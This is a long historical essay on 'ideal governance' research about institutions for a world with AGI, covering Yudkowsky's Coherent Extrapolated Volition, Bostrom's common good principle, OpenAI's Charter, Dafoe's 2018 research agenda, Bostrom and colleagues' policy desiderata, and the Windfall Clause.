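# Ideal governance research: what happened to the study of desirable institutions for a world with AGI

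## Before 2018: early answers to who should decide what superintelligence is for

Ideal governance is research on what values and institutions people would choose for a world with advanced artificial intelligence, if they could cooperate well enough to get what they chose. Researchers in this area study who should decide what very capable machines are for, how they should decide it, and who could change the decision afterwards. The name dates from 2018, when researchers made it one of three branches of the young field of AI governance. It was the least developed of the three at the time, and researchers did little work on it after 2020. It may never have grown, so "decline" may be the wrong word.

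AI governance means the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all fields. Both were hypothetical when the first proposals appeared.

One motive for asking so early was longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, gave the arithmetic behind it in a 2017 talk. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, that makes 10,000 trillion lives (assuming about a century for each), so even a slight reduction in the risk of losing them has a large expected value. He told his audience not to take the numbers too seriously. The calculation concerns extinction,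 but it extends easily to institutions, because if the first arrangements lasted, the same trillions of people would have to live under them. Dafoe was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research group at the University of Oxford whose founding director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ideal governance began there as a research programme, though some of its questions are older.

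### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky (2004), at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), gave an early and unusually detailed answer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that the first superintelligence should start from what humankind would want if people were in a better position to know what they wanted.

Yudkowsky starts by distinguishing a decision from a volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, while his volition is box B because he wants the diamond. A helper who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on everybody's volitions combined.

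The inputs are the minds of the humans alive at the time. The AI models each person in as much detail as it needs and works out how the person's wishes would change under four improvements. First, the person knows more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. Second, the person thinks faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it. Third, the person becomes more the person he wishes he were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition doesn't include the killing. Fourth, the AI supposes that people "had grown up farther together", so it has to model how they would argue with and influence one another, since nobody forms wishes in isolation. A person's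 volition also includes only those desires that he would want it to include, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

Yudkowsky had three measures of the doubt in each result. Spread is unpredictability. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with someone who would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

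Where the extrapolated wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, the AI acts on them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our remote future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons that nobody today can follow. Yudkowsky thought this would justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but not filling their lives with cheesecake. Where people's wishes diverge because humanity has not yet made up its mind, the AI keeps the options open. If the extrapolation as a whole proves too chaotic, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it shuts down.

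Yudkowsky meant all this only as a beginning. Once the AI had approximated humanity's volition, that volition could write its own "superintelligence, optimization process, legislative procedure, god, or constitution". He distinguished this purpose from designing a pleasant world to live in, and within two days of writing the essay he had moved his rules about degrees of agreement from the first category to the second. If they stayed in the starting procedure, they might require so much unanimity that humanity could never replace the programmers' first draft.

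Yudkowsky argued against simply giving the machine a list of good principles. People once accepted slavery as normal, and he expected that some common practice of today would look as bad to wiser descendants, so a fixed list would make its writers' moral mistakes permanent. Another problem was that lists leave things out. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and a machine given ten commandments might protect people from harm by restricting their liberty, because nobody had included liberty in the list. He also thought that programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who had no claim to a larger vote than anyone else.

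He backed this last point with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are able enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own errors. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew doing the same job. He would not take the advice "Follow the Qur'an." Any advice he would accept has to be advice they could follow too, and that pushes both sides towards extrapolating everyone's volition. The argument has force for people who already doubt themselves, but not for someone who just wants to own the world, a case Yudkowsky excluded by assumption. He also admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and that he did not know whether two careful projects would find that they had nothing to fight over.

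### Whose wishes, and would they agree?

The first large difficulty is choosing whose volition to extrapolate. Yudkowsky started with living humans and let the majority of their volitions decide whether to admit chimpanzees in a later round. Infants and people with severe brain damage were harder cases. An AI that extrapolated an infant purely as an individual might find no wish to become an adult human. This was one of his two reasons for starting from a collective volition instead of granting each person a separate wish. The other was that a collective could later vote to free its members, whereas a world that began with separate wishes could not switch to a collective volition. But this lets the first electorate decide who belongs to the second, so anyone left out of the first depends on the goodwill of its members.

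The same trouble arises within the electorate. Suppose only 20% of people care about fairness even after extrapolation. The other 80% might vote to disenfranchise them, or to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings, since neither would harm the majority. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" and refused to rule it out. When a reader pressed him, he replied that writing in a bill of rights would amount to taking over the world, and that if he set down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He instead offered a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who might look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The programmers could shut the system down but not steer it. In the essay, however, the programming team picks the judge, and Yudkowsky would also have allowed it about three tries at defining the procedure. So a small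 group keeps a good deal of the power that the scheme was supposed to take away.

Yudkowsky expected people's extrapolated wishes to cohere to some degree, because many quarrels rest on factual mistakes, bad reasoning or impulses that people would disown. He also suggested that hatreds would cancel out because each group hates a different enemy, while the wishes of people who love everyone would add up like the light in a laser. He had no data to support this analogy, and a philosopher who thinks some moral disagreements would survive full information has no reason to be persuaded by it. To his credit, he allowed that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the AI should fail visibly. Nobody can test in advance whether the wishes would cohere, because carrying out the procedure would take something close to a superintelligence.

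In 2004 Yudkowsky had the most developed proposal for a good future, but he advised people to leave the subject for later. He thought arguing about what the procedure would choose was like planning the victory party before the battle, because without a technical solution the builder's intentions would make no difference. Members of SL4, a mailing list on these subjects, could argue about the output only after donating to the Singularity Institute, at $10 for 48 hours, $200 for a year or $1,000 for a free pass "until the Singularity". They could still point out problems for free. It is unknown how many people the price kept quiet.

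### A beneficiary in place of a procedure

People worried about who would program the first superintelligence partly because there might never be a second. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. He thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form one. He argued that a singleton could end arms races, but that if it went bad there would be no other society left to copy, flee to or call on for help.

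Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) proposes a "common good principle", under which developers may build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and it must serve "widely shared ethical ideals". *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on the book, describes the problem behind the proposal. If several projects are close to success and the first will take most of the gains, each has a reason to skimp on safety. Collaboration would reduce the pressure to do so and spread the gains more evenly. The best time to agree on it is early, while no one knows who will come out ahead, but at that stage too few people think the matter important enough for a formal agreement. Bostrom therefore suggested that people begin by endorsing the principle.

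The principle leaves open which ideals are widely shared, who certifies that they are, and whether a small gain for the poor and an enormous one for the builders would count as benefiting everyone. It also attaches no consequence to a breach. One participant in the *Superintelligence 28* discussion doubted that the principle would last, because everyone would support it beforehand but whoever pulled ahead would then decline to share. This is a serious objection, since the principle appeals to people because they don't know who will win, and they will know by the time the winner is due to share. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage raised a different doubt in the same post. Many of Bostrom's proposals for collaboration, such as a highly secretive international project, assume that AI will improve fast once it is near, and they make less sense if building it takes long, hard work.

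In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar in California, where Bostrom spoke about how controlling AI and governing it affect each other. The meeting produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the last of which is nearly the same as Bostrom's principle. It adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". This excludes a country that builds superintelligence for itself, but not one that builds it alone and undertakes to rule on everyone's behalf. The second principle calls for funding research on questions including what set of values AI should have, so the signatories were relying on shared ideals that they thought somebody still had to find.

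Bill Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, noticed another gap. The principles cover openness about why an AI caused harm and about its part in judicial decisions, which he thought much too narrow for systems that would change all of human life. He wanted openness about what advanced systems are for. Without it, outsiders can hardly check whether a machine serves humanity or its owner. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for superintelligence development to be prohibited until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". It is again unclear who would determine whether the public had bought in.

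OpenAI, which intended to build AGI itself, set out its promise in its 2018 Charter. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gives the company the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says its primary fiduciary duty, like a trustee's duty to beneficiaries, is to humanity. If a value-aligned and safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it, typically when that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

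Trustees usually answer to beneficiaries who can take them to court, but humanity cannot sue OpenAI, and the Charter names no one to act on humanity's behalf. By default, then, OpenAI itself judges what counts as a benefit, which concentration of power is undue and which rival deserves its help. The promise about distribution had also weakened by then. Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings and found that in 2016 and 2017 the organisation wanted AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The Charter refers only to "broadly distributed benefits".

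Later texts have not filled the gap. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote that key decisions about AI need "democratic processes" and should not rest with AI labs alone, but he named no such process. His text also omits the Charter's undertaking to stop and assist a rival, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, a nonprofit that appoints the company's directors and can remove them has been meant to hold the company to its mission since October 2025. This is an actual institution, but the people to whom OpenAI says it owes its first duty have no vote in it.

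### Humanity's highest interests as a research task

Yudkowsky's essay names a procedure, and the two principles and the Charter name a beneficiary, but none of them describes a public body with members, limited powers and a way to remove those who misuse them. Yudkowsky left this out on purpose because he wanted humanity's volition to determine the constitution. At Asilomar the reason was probably the need for agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the groups there were looking for basic principles they could all accept, and a voting system for the world would hardly have been one of them.

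In 2017, Dafoe brought the question to people who worked on policy with a talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference in Boston. He said that research on "AI grand strategy" required a careful examination of humanity's highest interests in an age of transformative AI, along with study of the international dynamics and of strategies for a good outcome. He spent most of the talk on why AI deserved such attention, discussing topics from the death tolls of great wars to the pace of machine learning. The short section on strategy covered races between companies and countries, military balance, the economics of AI and, last, governance. There he asked what electoral system or voting rules should bind an organisation that decides how to test and deploy superintelligence. He reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind were asking much the same thing, but their version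 was which voting rule "we" should use to control "our" superintelligence, which assumes that the builders pick the rule.

An audience member asked Dafoe whether a governance board for AI might be a panel of experts or an open democracy. He said he had no prescription, but described a trade-off. Many people regard the United Nations General Assembly as legitimate because every country has a vote, but it is not the most effective international body, and those with the power to enact an ideal proposal might reject it. He wanted any regime to have a written constitution based on common-good principles, enough transparency for citizens to see that the developers were following it, and a peaceful way to change the leadership. These conditions are sensible, but they are little help in choosing between a company, an alliance and a world republic, since each could meet them.

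Dafoe's own discipline was not much help. When he presented this work at Yale, somebody asked how he would study it empirically, and he could only reply that it is hard to get data on the future. In Boston, he mentioned a conjecture that aligning AI with human values might not be very hard, given enough time for testing. The last questioner found this too optimistic, since people had argued for thousands of years over what a good life is. Dafoe answered that the conjecture covered only a single person who knows what he wants and builds a machine to pursue it. He said that combining many people's preferences and working out what people ought to want were two separate problems. He asked the audience for help with both, and the next year he included them in his research agenda for the field.

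## 2018: ideal governance becomes a research programme

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, published on 27 August, divided the new field into three clusters of research: the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance. He was then director of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a small group within the Future of Humanity Institute. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the abstract of a talk Dafoe gave at Stanford that January, contains the same three clusters, but calls the third "AI governance", which was also his name for the whole field. In January he asked which options for global governance were available, given the technology and the politics, and what to work towards, while in August he asked what people would build if they could cooperate well enough, whether or not that option was available yet.

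He explained the three clusters by comparing AI governance to building a new city. Someone who studies the technical landscape looks at things like the price and strength of steel. Someone who studies politics asks what developers, residents and businesses each want, how they might harm one another and how they could cooperate instead. Someone who studies ideal governance does the job of a planner, working out which infrastructure, laws and norms would make the best city and proposing master plans that the others might agree on.

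The same division of labour applies to an international AI race. Technical researchers would estimate how soon dangerous capabilities might arrive and whether outsiders could tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Politics researchers would study what starts a race and how countries get out of it. Ideal governance researchers would study what the rivals should build together once they stop racing.

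*What if AI development goes well*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum that credits Dafoe with first identifying the sub-field, applies the approach on a smaller scale, to a private AI lab. A conventional researcher might begin with the regulations and incentives that labs face today, while someone working on ideal governance would ask what a lab committed to safety would have in its constitution. Dafoe himself wanted models of global governance that settle what kinds of AI people develop and deploy, who may do so, for what purposes and under what constraints.

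He gave this four pages. The technical landscape takes up 19 pages of the agenda and AI politics 14.

### Values and principles

Dafoe divided the cluster into three parts and began with what the institutions are for. He asked which values and principles different groups could unite around, and what publics, cultural groups, AI researchers, elites, governments and corporations each want from AI, soon and in the long term. Surveys and interviews can answer much of this. They help less with his next question, how best to mediate between competing groups and conflicting values, because people also disagree about what counts as fair mediation. He also asked what trends such as secularisation, nationalism and growing inequality imply about the values these groups will hold decades from now.

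Values change, so Dafoe asks whether anyone can anticipate how they will change or ought to change and, if not, whether there are principles that will "learn with us" and keep people from making large mistakes in the meantime. Elsewhere in the agenda he asks what values humanity would want its institutions to pursue "if we understood ourselves and the world better". This is very nearly Yudkowsky's question of 2004, and Dafoe thanks Yudkowsky among many others in his acknowledgements. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to work out the answer, while Dafoe gave the question to scholars of ethics, psychology, public opinion, culture and religion, who can at least start before a superintelligence exists. But these scholars can't compute what people would want if they knew more, so they would have to argue about it, and nobody would be obliged to accept their conclusions.

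He had few answers of his own. He referred readers to *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) for principles suited to a world with superintelligence. The paper lists qualities that good policy should have but contains no institutional designs. He then picked out two overarching principles, security and autonomy, which he said are in tension. Security means safe AI plus what he calls conditional stabilisation, roughly the ability to stop world-destroying technology if necessary. Autonomy includes freedom, continuity and the sovereignty of states.

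### Institutions and mechanisms

The conflict between the two principles is clearest in the part on institutions. To protect people from misaligned AI and other new technologies, Dafoe thought the world might need central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects by someone who could quickly shut them down. A group of cooperating powers might manage this, but it might require a concentration of power and authority. Each of these measures would reduce someone's autonomy. For example, a state that lets inspectors close its laboratories gives up some sovereignty, and the researchers who work there lose some freedom. Dafoe therefore asked for the "least infringing" arrangements that would still keep the world stable.

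He also asked which new capabilities might ease the conflict, how likely they are and what could make them more likely. One example, from his discussion of surveillance in the politics cluster, is that some kinds of encryption let a computer search data for signs of a crime without anyone seeing the unencrypted data. An inspectorate with such tools might check what an AI project is doing and learn little else about it. This would reduce the loss of privacy, but the inspectors would still need the power to act on what they found, and someone would have to control them.

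Dafoe wanted institutions that resist "drift and hijacking", and he described the risks as ranging from totalitarian capture to tyranny of the majority. In totalitarian capture, a leader or faction takes over the institution and uses its powers to rule everyone else. In a tyranny of the majority, which Yudkowsky had refused to rule out, most members use the voting rules against the rest, and the institution may still be following those rules exactly. Dafoe listed the protections that countries already use in various combinations: regular, free and fair elections, protected political expression, the rule of law with independent judges, division of power, limits on the state, constitutional rights and federalism.

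The items on this list are familiar, but combining them for this purpose would be hard. Elections help citizens remove a would-be dictator but do little for a permanent minority. Rights and vetoes protect the minority, but they also slow down an authority that may have to stop a dangerous project within days. Giving the authority more power to provide security also makes it more attractive to anyone who wants to capture it. AI may also weaken some existing protections. Dafoe noted in the politics cluster that dictators have historically needed officers and soldiers willing to carry out repression, and that autonomous weapons could remove this check. In that case, a constitution copied from an existing democracy would lack a safeguard that the original drafters never had to write down.

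Dafoe asked for detail on the constitutional foundation, on who is entitled to make which decisions, under what conditions and by what voting rules, and on who receives what information. He also wanted proposals to be compatible with the interests of powerful governments and firms, so that these would accept them and keep to them. This is sensible, but it can limit how ideal a proposal is, because the arrangement that the strongest countries would accept may differ from the one most people would choose. Dafoe did not say how far a designer should depart from what most people would choose in order to win the strongest countries' acceptance.

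The boundary with politics is also unclear. Dafoe places his four models of international control in the politics cluster. They range from an agency that sets safety standards to one with a monopoly on dangerous AI. In the same cluster, he refers readers to the ideal governance section for the desirable properties of a "candidate world hegemon", but he never mentions a hegemon in that section's four pages, so readers have to infer the properties from its general requirements.

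### Positive visions

In the last part, a single paragraph, Dafoe said he did not expect work on values and institutions to produce a simple solution any time soon. He thought a simple, broadly appealing picture of what cooperation could bring would be extremely useful in the meantime. He argued that because safe development would bring vast benefits and unsafe development vast harm, rivals would be foolish to fight over who gets the larger share if the fight made a safe outcome less likely. He asked how to communicate this simply, clearly and evocatively, and his only suggestion, in a footnote, was "Paretotopia?" The word combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

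In the politics cluster, Dafoe listed six conditions that make international cooperation on AI more likely. A good vision of ideal governance helps with two of them, since it could persuade the parties that they have a strong common interest and give them a simple, appealing idea of what to agree on. The other four are trust, easy verification, little risk to a party if its partner cheats, and weak incentives to cheat. A government can find the vision attractive and still race because it fears that its rival will sign the agreement and keep racing in secret.

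### Reasons to start early

Dafoe gave several reasons for studying ideal governance before AGI existed. He argued that people who have worked out what they are trying to achieve are better able to steer events towards it. A shared vision can also help rivals coordinate, provided that its designers understand the worries of people and elites from different backgrounds.

Dafoe thought the findings would be useful to firms and governments straight away, because present and future governance problems overlap. An international AI coalition would need a constitutional commitment to a common good, a way for its members' publics and leaders to check that it is well run, and a credible way to show outsiders that it is no threat to them. An AI company needs much the same. He saw the main differences as how many people's interests the institution has to represent, whether it has to compete militarily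 and economically, and how much is at stake. If researchers found a model that was appealing, realistic, robust and self-enforcing, it could give countries stuck in rivalry something to aim for, and the remaining problem would be "sequencing", or how to get there from the present. That problem is bigger than this suggests, because an agreement that would be stable once everyone had joined can still be out of reach if whoever slows down first runs the greatest risk.

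Dafoe's other practical reason was that people should build the principles they will need later into institutions now, while the stakes are low. His example was commitments to redistribute future wealth, which may be cheap today because people care less about distant losses, an extra billion means little to someone who is already very rich, and nobody knows who will have the money. A company in the United States or China in 2018 could promise away an enormous hypothetical fortune at little cost. As with Bostrom's common good principle, the winner may refuse to pay, though a legally binding commitment would answer part of this objection.

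But Cullen O'Keefe, whose report on binding commitments is in GovAI's 2019 annual report, warned that the arrival of transformative AI might be turbulent enough to make earlier agreements useless or even harmful. He proposed legal tools for designing agreements with this in mind. Dafoe's agenda contains the same conflict. He wanted principles that could change as people learned, but he also wanted to fix principles in institutions before people had learned very much. These aims conflict because making a rule easy to correct also makes it easy for a powerful winner to discard.

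### The least developed cluster

Dafoe advised people in AI governance to put substantial effort into learning from and recruiting experts who already study institutions, "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". These experts include political scientists, who study how different systems of government behave; political theorists, who study constitutions; and scholars of public and social choice, who analyse voting mathematically. He also warned that advanced AI could change the problem so much that earlier insights become less relevant. Recruits would therefore have the difficult task of judging which parts of their discipline still hold.

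Recruits also had professional reasons to hesitate. Dafoe said in a podcast interview that almost all the political scientists he had spoken to found the project important and interesting (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world...*). The trouble was method, as it had been at Yale. He wanted the question to guide the research, and compared the alternative to looking for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. In his agenda, though, he tells researchers to weigh how tractable a question is, and counts it as more tractable if they have a well-defined strategy for it, can tackle it in isolation or can reduce it to questions of fact. Most questions about ideal governance are not very tractable by this test, but they are very neglected, which counts in their favour under another of his criteria.

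Dafoe called the cluster "the least developed in this document" and in the AI governance community. The centre's own work is consistent with this. *Governing AI* (Creighton 2018), published in the week the agenda appeared, lists the centre's current projects as described by Jade Leung, a researcher there. They covered China's AI strategy, cooperation between firms and governments, models of technology races, and the distribution of talent and hardware, all of which belong to the other two clusters. GovAI's 2018 annual report lists five full-time researchers and summarises ten pieces of work. Only the paper on policy for superintelligence by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn is directly about ideal governance, although Miles Brundage's case for conditional optimism about AI, written for the European Parliament, comes close to a positive vision.

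The centre had also received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's grant summary, in *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), states that the need to design new institutions for AGI "has so far inspired very little academic work". The money went to four other subjects: Chinese AI research and policy, relations between governments and firms, ways to verify agreements, and the strategic properties of AI systems. Verification would matter to any future institution, but none of the four addresses what that institution should be. The group's five members had a lot to do and may have thought the other subjects more urgent or easier to begin, so this doesn't show that anybody had rejected ideal governance.

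By January 2019 Dafoe had added a fourth item, "policy", to the original three. His slides for a talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, describe it as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. The Future of Life Institute's conference programme, *Beneficial AGI 2019* (2019), dates the talk to 5 January. Ideal governance still included values, principles, positive visions and institutional design, and now also "norm building", but the only project he listed under it was his paper with Bostrom and Flynn. Under policy he put the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to share extreme profits from AI with all of humanity. The previous August he had used this sort of early commitment to argue for ideal governance. The change gave a separate heading to the part of the work with the most obvious present use. He gives no reason for the split in the slides, and it may only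 have been a clearer way to organise the talk.

Dafoe's questions about ideal governance, slightly condensed, are these:

1. What do different groups want from AI, and which values and principles could they agree on?
2. How should institutions mediate between competing groups and conflicting values?
3. Which principles would let institutions learn as people's understanding of their own values improves?
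4. Which arrangements would provide enough security at the least cost to autonomy?
5. What constitution, voting rules and division of powers would resist both totalitarian capture and tyranny of the majority?
6. How could such a regime assure powerful governments and firms that it is compatible with their interests?
7. Which principles and commitments can people put into institutions now, while the stakes are low?
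8. What simple and widely appealing vision of the future would motivate rivals to cooperate?

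## 2016 to 2020: directions for policy instead of a blueprint

Bostrom and colleagues offer a method for recommending institutions to people with conflicting values without first taking a side. They drafted their paper in 2016, revised it in 2018 and published it in 2020 in a book on the ethics of AI. Dafoe's 2018 agenda refers readers to it for principles. They assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence will arrive this century, and ask how its arrival should change the priorities of people who already have political views.

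### The vector field

Bostrom and colleagues look only for changes of direction in policy, because they want results that people of many ideologies could use, as well as governments and firms looking after their own interests. A philosopher would normally defend one moral or political theory and derive policies from it, or assume a theory for the sake of argument and then try others, but they do neither.

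Their example is economic equality. Let X be the emphasis that someone thinks states should give to equality now, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The method is to find a function, f_Y(X), that gives the emphasis the same person should put on equality once Y holds. In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount to everybody's X, so a socialist and a libertarian both put more emphasis on equality but remain as far apart as they were. In a more complicated case, people should also change their idea of equality, because some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others start to matter.

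In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Bostrom and colleagues use the term as a metaphor in which each point is a political position and the arrow shows which way its holder should move. They never calculate the arrows.

The method works only if the arrows form some pattern. If Y pushed each ideology in a different direction, f would be "nothing more than a lookup table", with a separate entry for each ideology, and researchers would have to go back to arguing for particular theories. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow, such as "attack each other more", even though superintelligence might give each of two sides more reason to attack the other.

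### Twelve desiderata

Bostrom and colleagues propose twelve desiderata, which describe qualities a good policy should have but don't specify the policy itself. They group the desiderata under efficiency, allocation, population and process, and derive each from something unusual about a world approaching superintelligence.

Efficiency concerns the size of the total benefit. Superintelligence could raise the limits of production enormously and perhaps free people from ageing, so it matters more than usual that humanity achieves this progress, and soon enough for people now alive to benefit (expeditious progress). Superintelligence could also destroy humanity, which calls for better control techniques and a cautious approach (AI safety). Rivals might race each other, or someone might discover a doomsday device that is cheap to build. If only drastic measures can prevent a catastrophe, somebody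 must be able to take them in time, by forming a singleton, watching the whole world intensively or suppressing dangerous knowledge (conditional stabilisation). Rapid change could also break old agreements and happen too fast for lawmakers to keep up, so the path should avoid chaos and conflict (non-turbulence).

Allocation concerns who gets what. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk, and fairness requires that she also get a share of the gains (universal benefit). Wealth and power might become concentrated among very few people or be redistributed almost at random. For example, machines that replace workers would shift income from wages to the owners of capital, and automated surveillance could let a regime survive without public support. People who dislike such shifts, or expect to lose by them, have reason to want a stable transition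 (continuity). Nobody yet knows who will win, so insurance appeals to most people, who would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives. The last allocation desideratum is epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical symbol for a tiny positive quantity. In a very rich world, a tiny fraction of resources could satisfy many values that people object to satisfying only because it would use up resources.

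The population desiderata concern the possibility that digital minds could be created cheaply and in vast numbers. Under them, societies should avoid mistreating digital minds that can feel, and should coordinate the creation of new ones so that copying doesn't drive incomes down to subsistence or let copies outvote everyone else.

Process concerns how people make the decisions. The situation would be new and highly technical, so those in charge would need wisdom, technical understanding and a readiness to think from first principles. Events might move faster than countries can negotiate treaties, so those in charge would also need to act quickly and decisively or find a way to slow events down. Some familiar norms, such as relying on consent, might stop working, so institutions should be able to adapt them. If an AI could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, a person's agreement would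 no longer show that the deal was acceptable, and the law might have to require each person to have their own AI adviser.

### An illustration with numbers

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate epsilon-magnanimity with a hypothetical guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every person. For the 7.6 billion people they assume, this would cost $304 trillion a year, nearly four times the roughly $81 trillion the world produced in 2017. Spending 5% of 2017 output would have paid each person about $530.

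The same 5% would pay for the whole scheme if the world economy grew to about $6.1 quadrillion, 75 times its size in 2017. (The factor is nearer 50 if one adjusts output for differences in prices between countries.) Growing 75-fold takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. But the economist Robin Hanson has argued that after human-level machine intelligence the economy might double every year or even every month.

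Someone who cares a little about sharing might reasonably oppose the scheme today, since it is unaffordable and a smaller version might discourage people from working. In the richer world it costs a twentieth of output and machines do most of the work, so a small X is enough to justify a generous policy. But if X is zero, f leaves it at zero. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a planner who tolerates factory farming because it makes meat cheap. If she cares about animals even slightly, she will discourage it once the world is rich enough, but no amount of wealth will change her policy if she doesn't care at all. They conclude that in a very rich world, preventing zero generosity is more important than raising the average. This seems right, but it wouldn't persuade a winner whose X is zero or who prefers his rivals poor, and he is the person others would most need to persuade.

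### What the list is for

People's interests also favour different directions on some issues. The rich have an interest in continuity, while a poor person would gain on average if a lottery reassigned everyone's fortune, as Bostrom and colleagues admit in a footnote. They reply that people who favour redistribution on unselfish grounds usually want less inequality, not a few of the poor swapping places with the rich. That is a good answer to an egalitarian but not to a self-interested poor person, and the method is supposed to serve private interests too. People who hope that superintelligence will save their own lives will also accept less delay than those who mainly care about the distant future.

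A reader who summarized the paper online in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* praised its recommendations as "reasonable and simple" but was unsure of its goal. He could not tell what share of the important desiderata the list covers or why anyone should list them so early. His best guess was that Bostrom, who was starting a policy group under Dafoe, had written down the policy implications of his book as an obvious starting point. He also thought that the sections on allocation and process would apply to any technological revolution. One commenter doubted that the arrows form much of a pattern, since new facts might have quite different effects on someone who values material consumption and someone who values dignity and relationships.

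According to the reader's summary, Bostrom and colleagues had revised the paper by 2018, putting the vector field into the title and text and replacing a single desideratum, "responsibility and wisdom", with the three on process. The revision explains the method better but does not rank the desiderata, which conflict. For example, a body that can impose global rules within days will find it hard to consult the people who must live under them. Few people would reject any item on the list, so the list can't settle many disagreements by itself.

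It can still help people check a concrete proposal for omissions, which is how Bostrom and colleagues intended it to be used. They left the proposals to further research and added that each would probably have to suit a particular actor's powers and constraints.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is one such proposal, for AI companies. In a 2019 talk, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe presented it as a way to serve Bostrom's common good principle. A conference paper and a longer report followed from GovAI. The report, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), describes a voluntary but legally binding promise by a firm to give away part of its profits if they ever become extreme. Its rough threshold for a windfall is annual profits, before income tax, of 1% of the world's total output.

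The payments work like a progressive income tax. The table uses the report's illustrative rates and its example of a firm that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band that the firm gives | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
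| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The firm owes $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profits. Shared equally among 7.6 billion people, this comes to about $64 each. The total is enormous for a charity, but each person's share is far below a guaranteed income of $40,000.

Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profits were about 0.06% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one existing firm in the second band, Saudi Aramco, and no firm in history that had reached the third. They tie the bands to world output so that growth doesn't turn ordinary profits into a windfall. The 1% band gives firms practice in paying while the sums are small, and would help show a court that they meant to be bound. Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, so a firm always keeps more by earning more.

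### Would the promise hold?

Many large American firms are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interests and courts expect charitable gifts to be reasonable. The courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A firm whose profits equaled 2% of world output would owe slightly more than that limit under the clause.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors make it. They suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit and would then owe $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. They reduce each payment by 10% for every year of waiting, allow for the 99% chance of owing nothing, and get a cost of $649 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year in the same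 dollars. (They multiply by 0.9 for each year. Dividing by 1.1, the usual method, gives nearly $1.1 billion, which doesn't change the argument.) They also compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He eventually made over $5.3 billion from them, but that doesn't make the grant unreasonable at the time.

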